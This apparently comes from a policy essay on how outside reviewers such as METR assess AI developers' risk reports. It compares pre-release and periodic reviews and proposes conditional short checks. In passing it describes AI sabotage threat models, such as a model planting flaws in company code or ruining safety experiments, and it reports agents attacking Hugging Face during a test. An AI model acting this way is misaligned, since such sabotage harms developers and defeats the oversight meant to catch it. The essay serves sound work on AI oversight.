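All four of METR's reviews came too late to affect a release. The fastest, on sabotage by Opus 4.6, took about a month, and the 2025 pilot took ten weeks. The review of Anthropic's August report appeared almost four months after the date the report described. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to dates in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

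A government could instead require a review before every release, as Third Way proposes. The reviewer would examine the model about to be released and could still prevent harm. But the review would have to fit into the weeks before launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company's safety teams are already under pressure to sign off early during that period. The reviewer would also get fewer answers to follow-up questions, and a follow-up question exposed the mistake in the 2025 pilot.

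Review before release also starts too late for some dangers. Most of the sabotage that METR considered would happen inside an AI company, for instance when a model plants a flaw in the company's code or ruins a safety experiment. A model can do this without being released, and a company that never released its most dangerous model would never trigger the review. Much of Anthropic's acceleration came from internal models that it hadn't released, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

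Periodic reviews can cover internal use, and the reviewer has time to investigate. However, a new model may appear the day after a review ends. In May, METR published its review of the February 2026 report, but the review didn't apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

The two can work together if a periodic review states the conditions under which its conclusion holds. Anthropic's reports already do something like this. The 2025 pilot specified which later models its argument would cover, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was one of them. For Opus 4.6, METR wanted another condition, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

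Suppose a full review in January finds that Heron's risk is low as long as it completes fewer than 20 exercises when allowed repeated attempts and the filter stays on. When the developer wants to release an updated version in March, a reviewer can check those two conditions in a few days. If the new version completes 23 exercises, the developer has to wait for another full review.

The usefulness of the short check depends on its conditions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals, but METR thought the changes in training were too large for the similarity to be very reassuring. A condition such as "no major change in training" would therefore lead to the same argument, while a test score or a list of permitted uses would leave less to dispute.

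Someone also has to be responsible for ordering the full review. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some authority over the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. METR reviewed part of it through a separate arrangement with the company. For risks from internal use, the short check would have to happen before the developer's staff start using the model widely, and only the developer knows when that is. A law could require the developer to notify the reviewer at that point. California already has a weaker version of this requirement, which makes developers provide regular summaries of internal risks.
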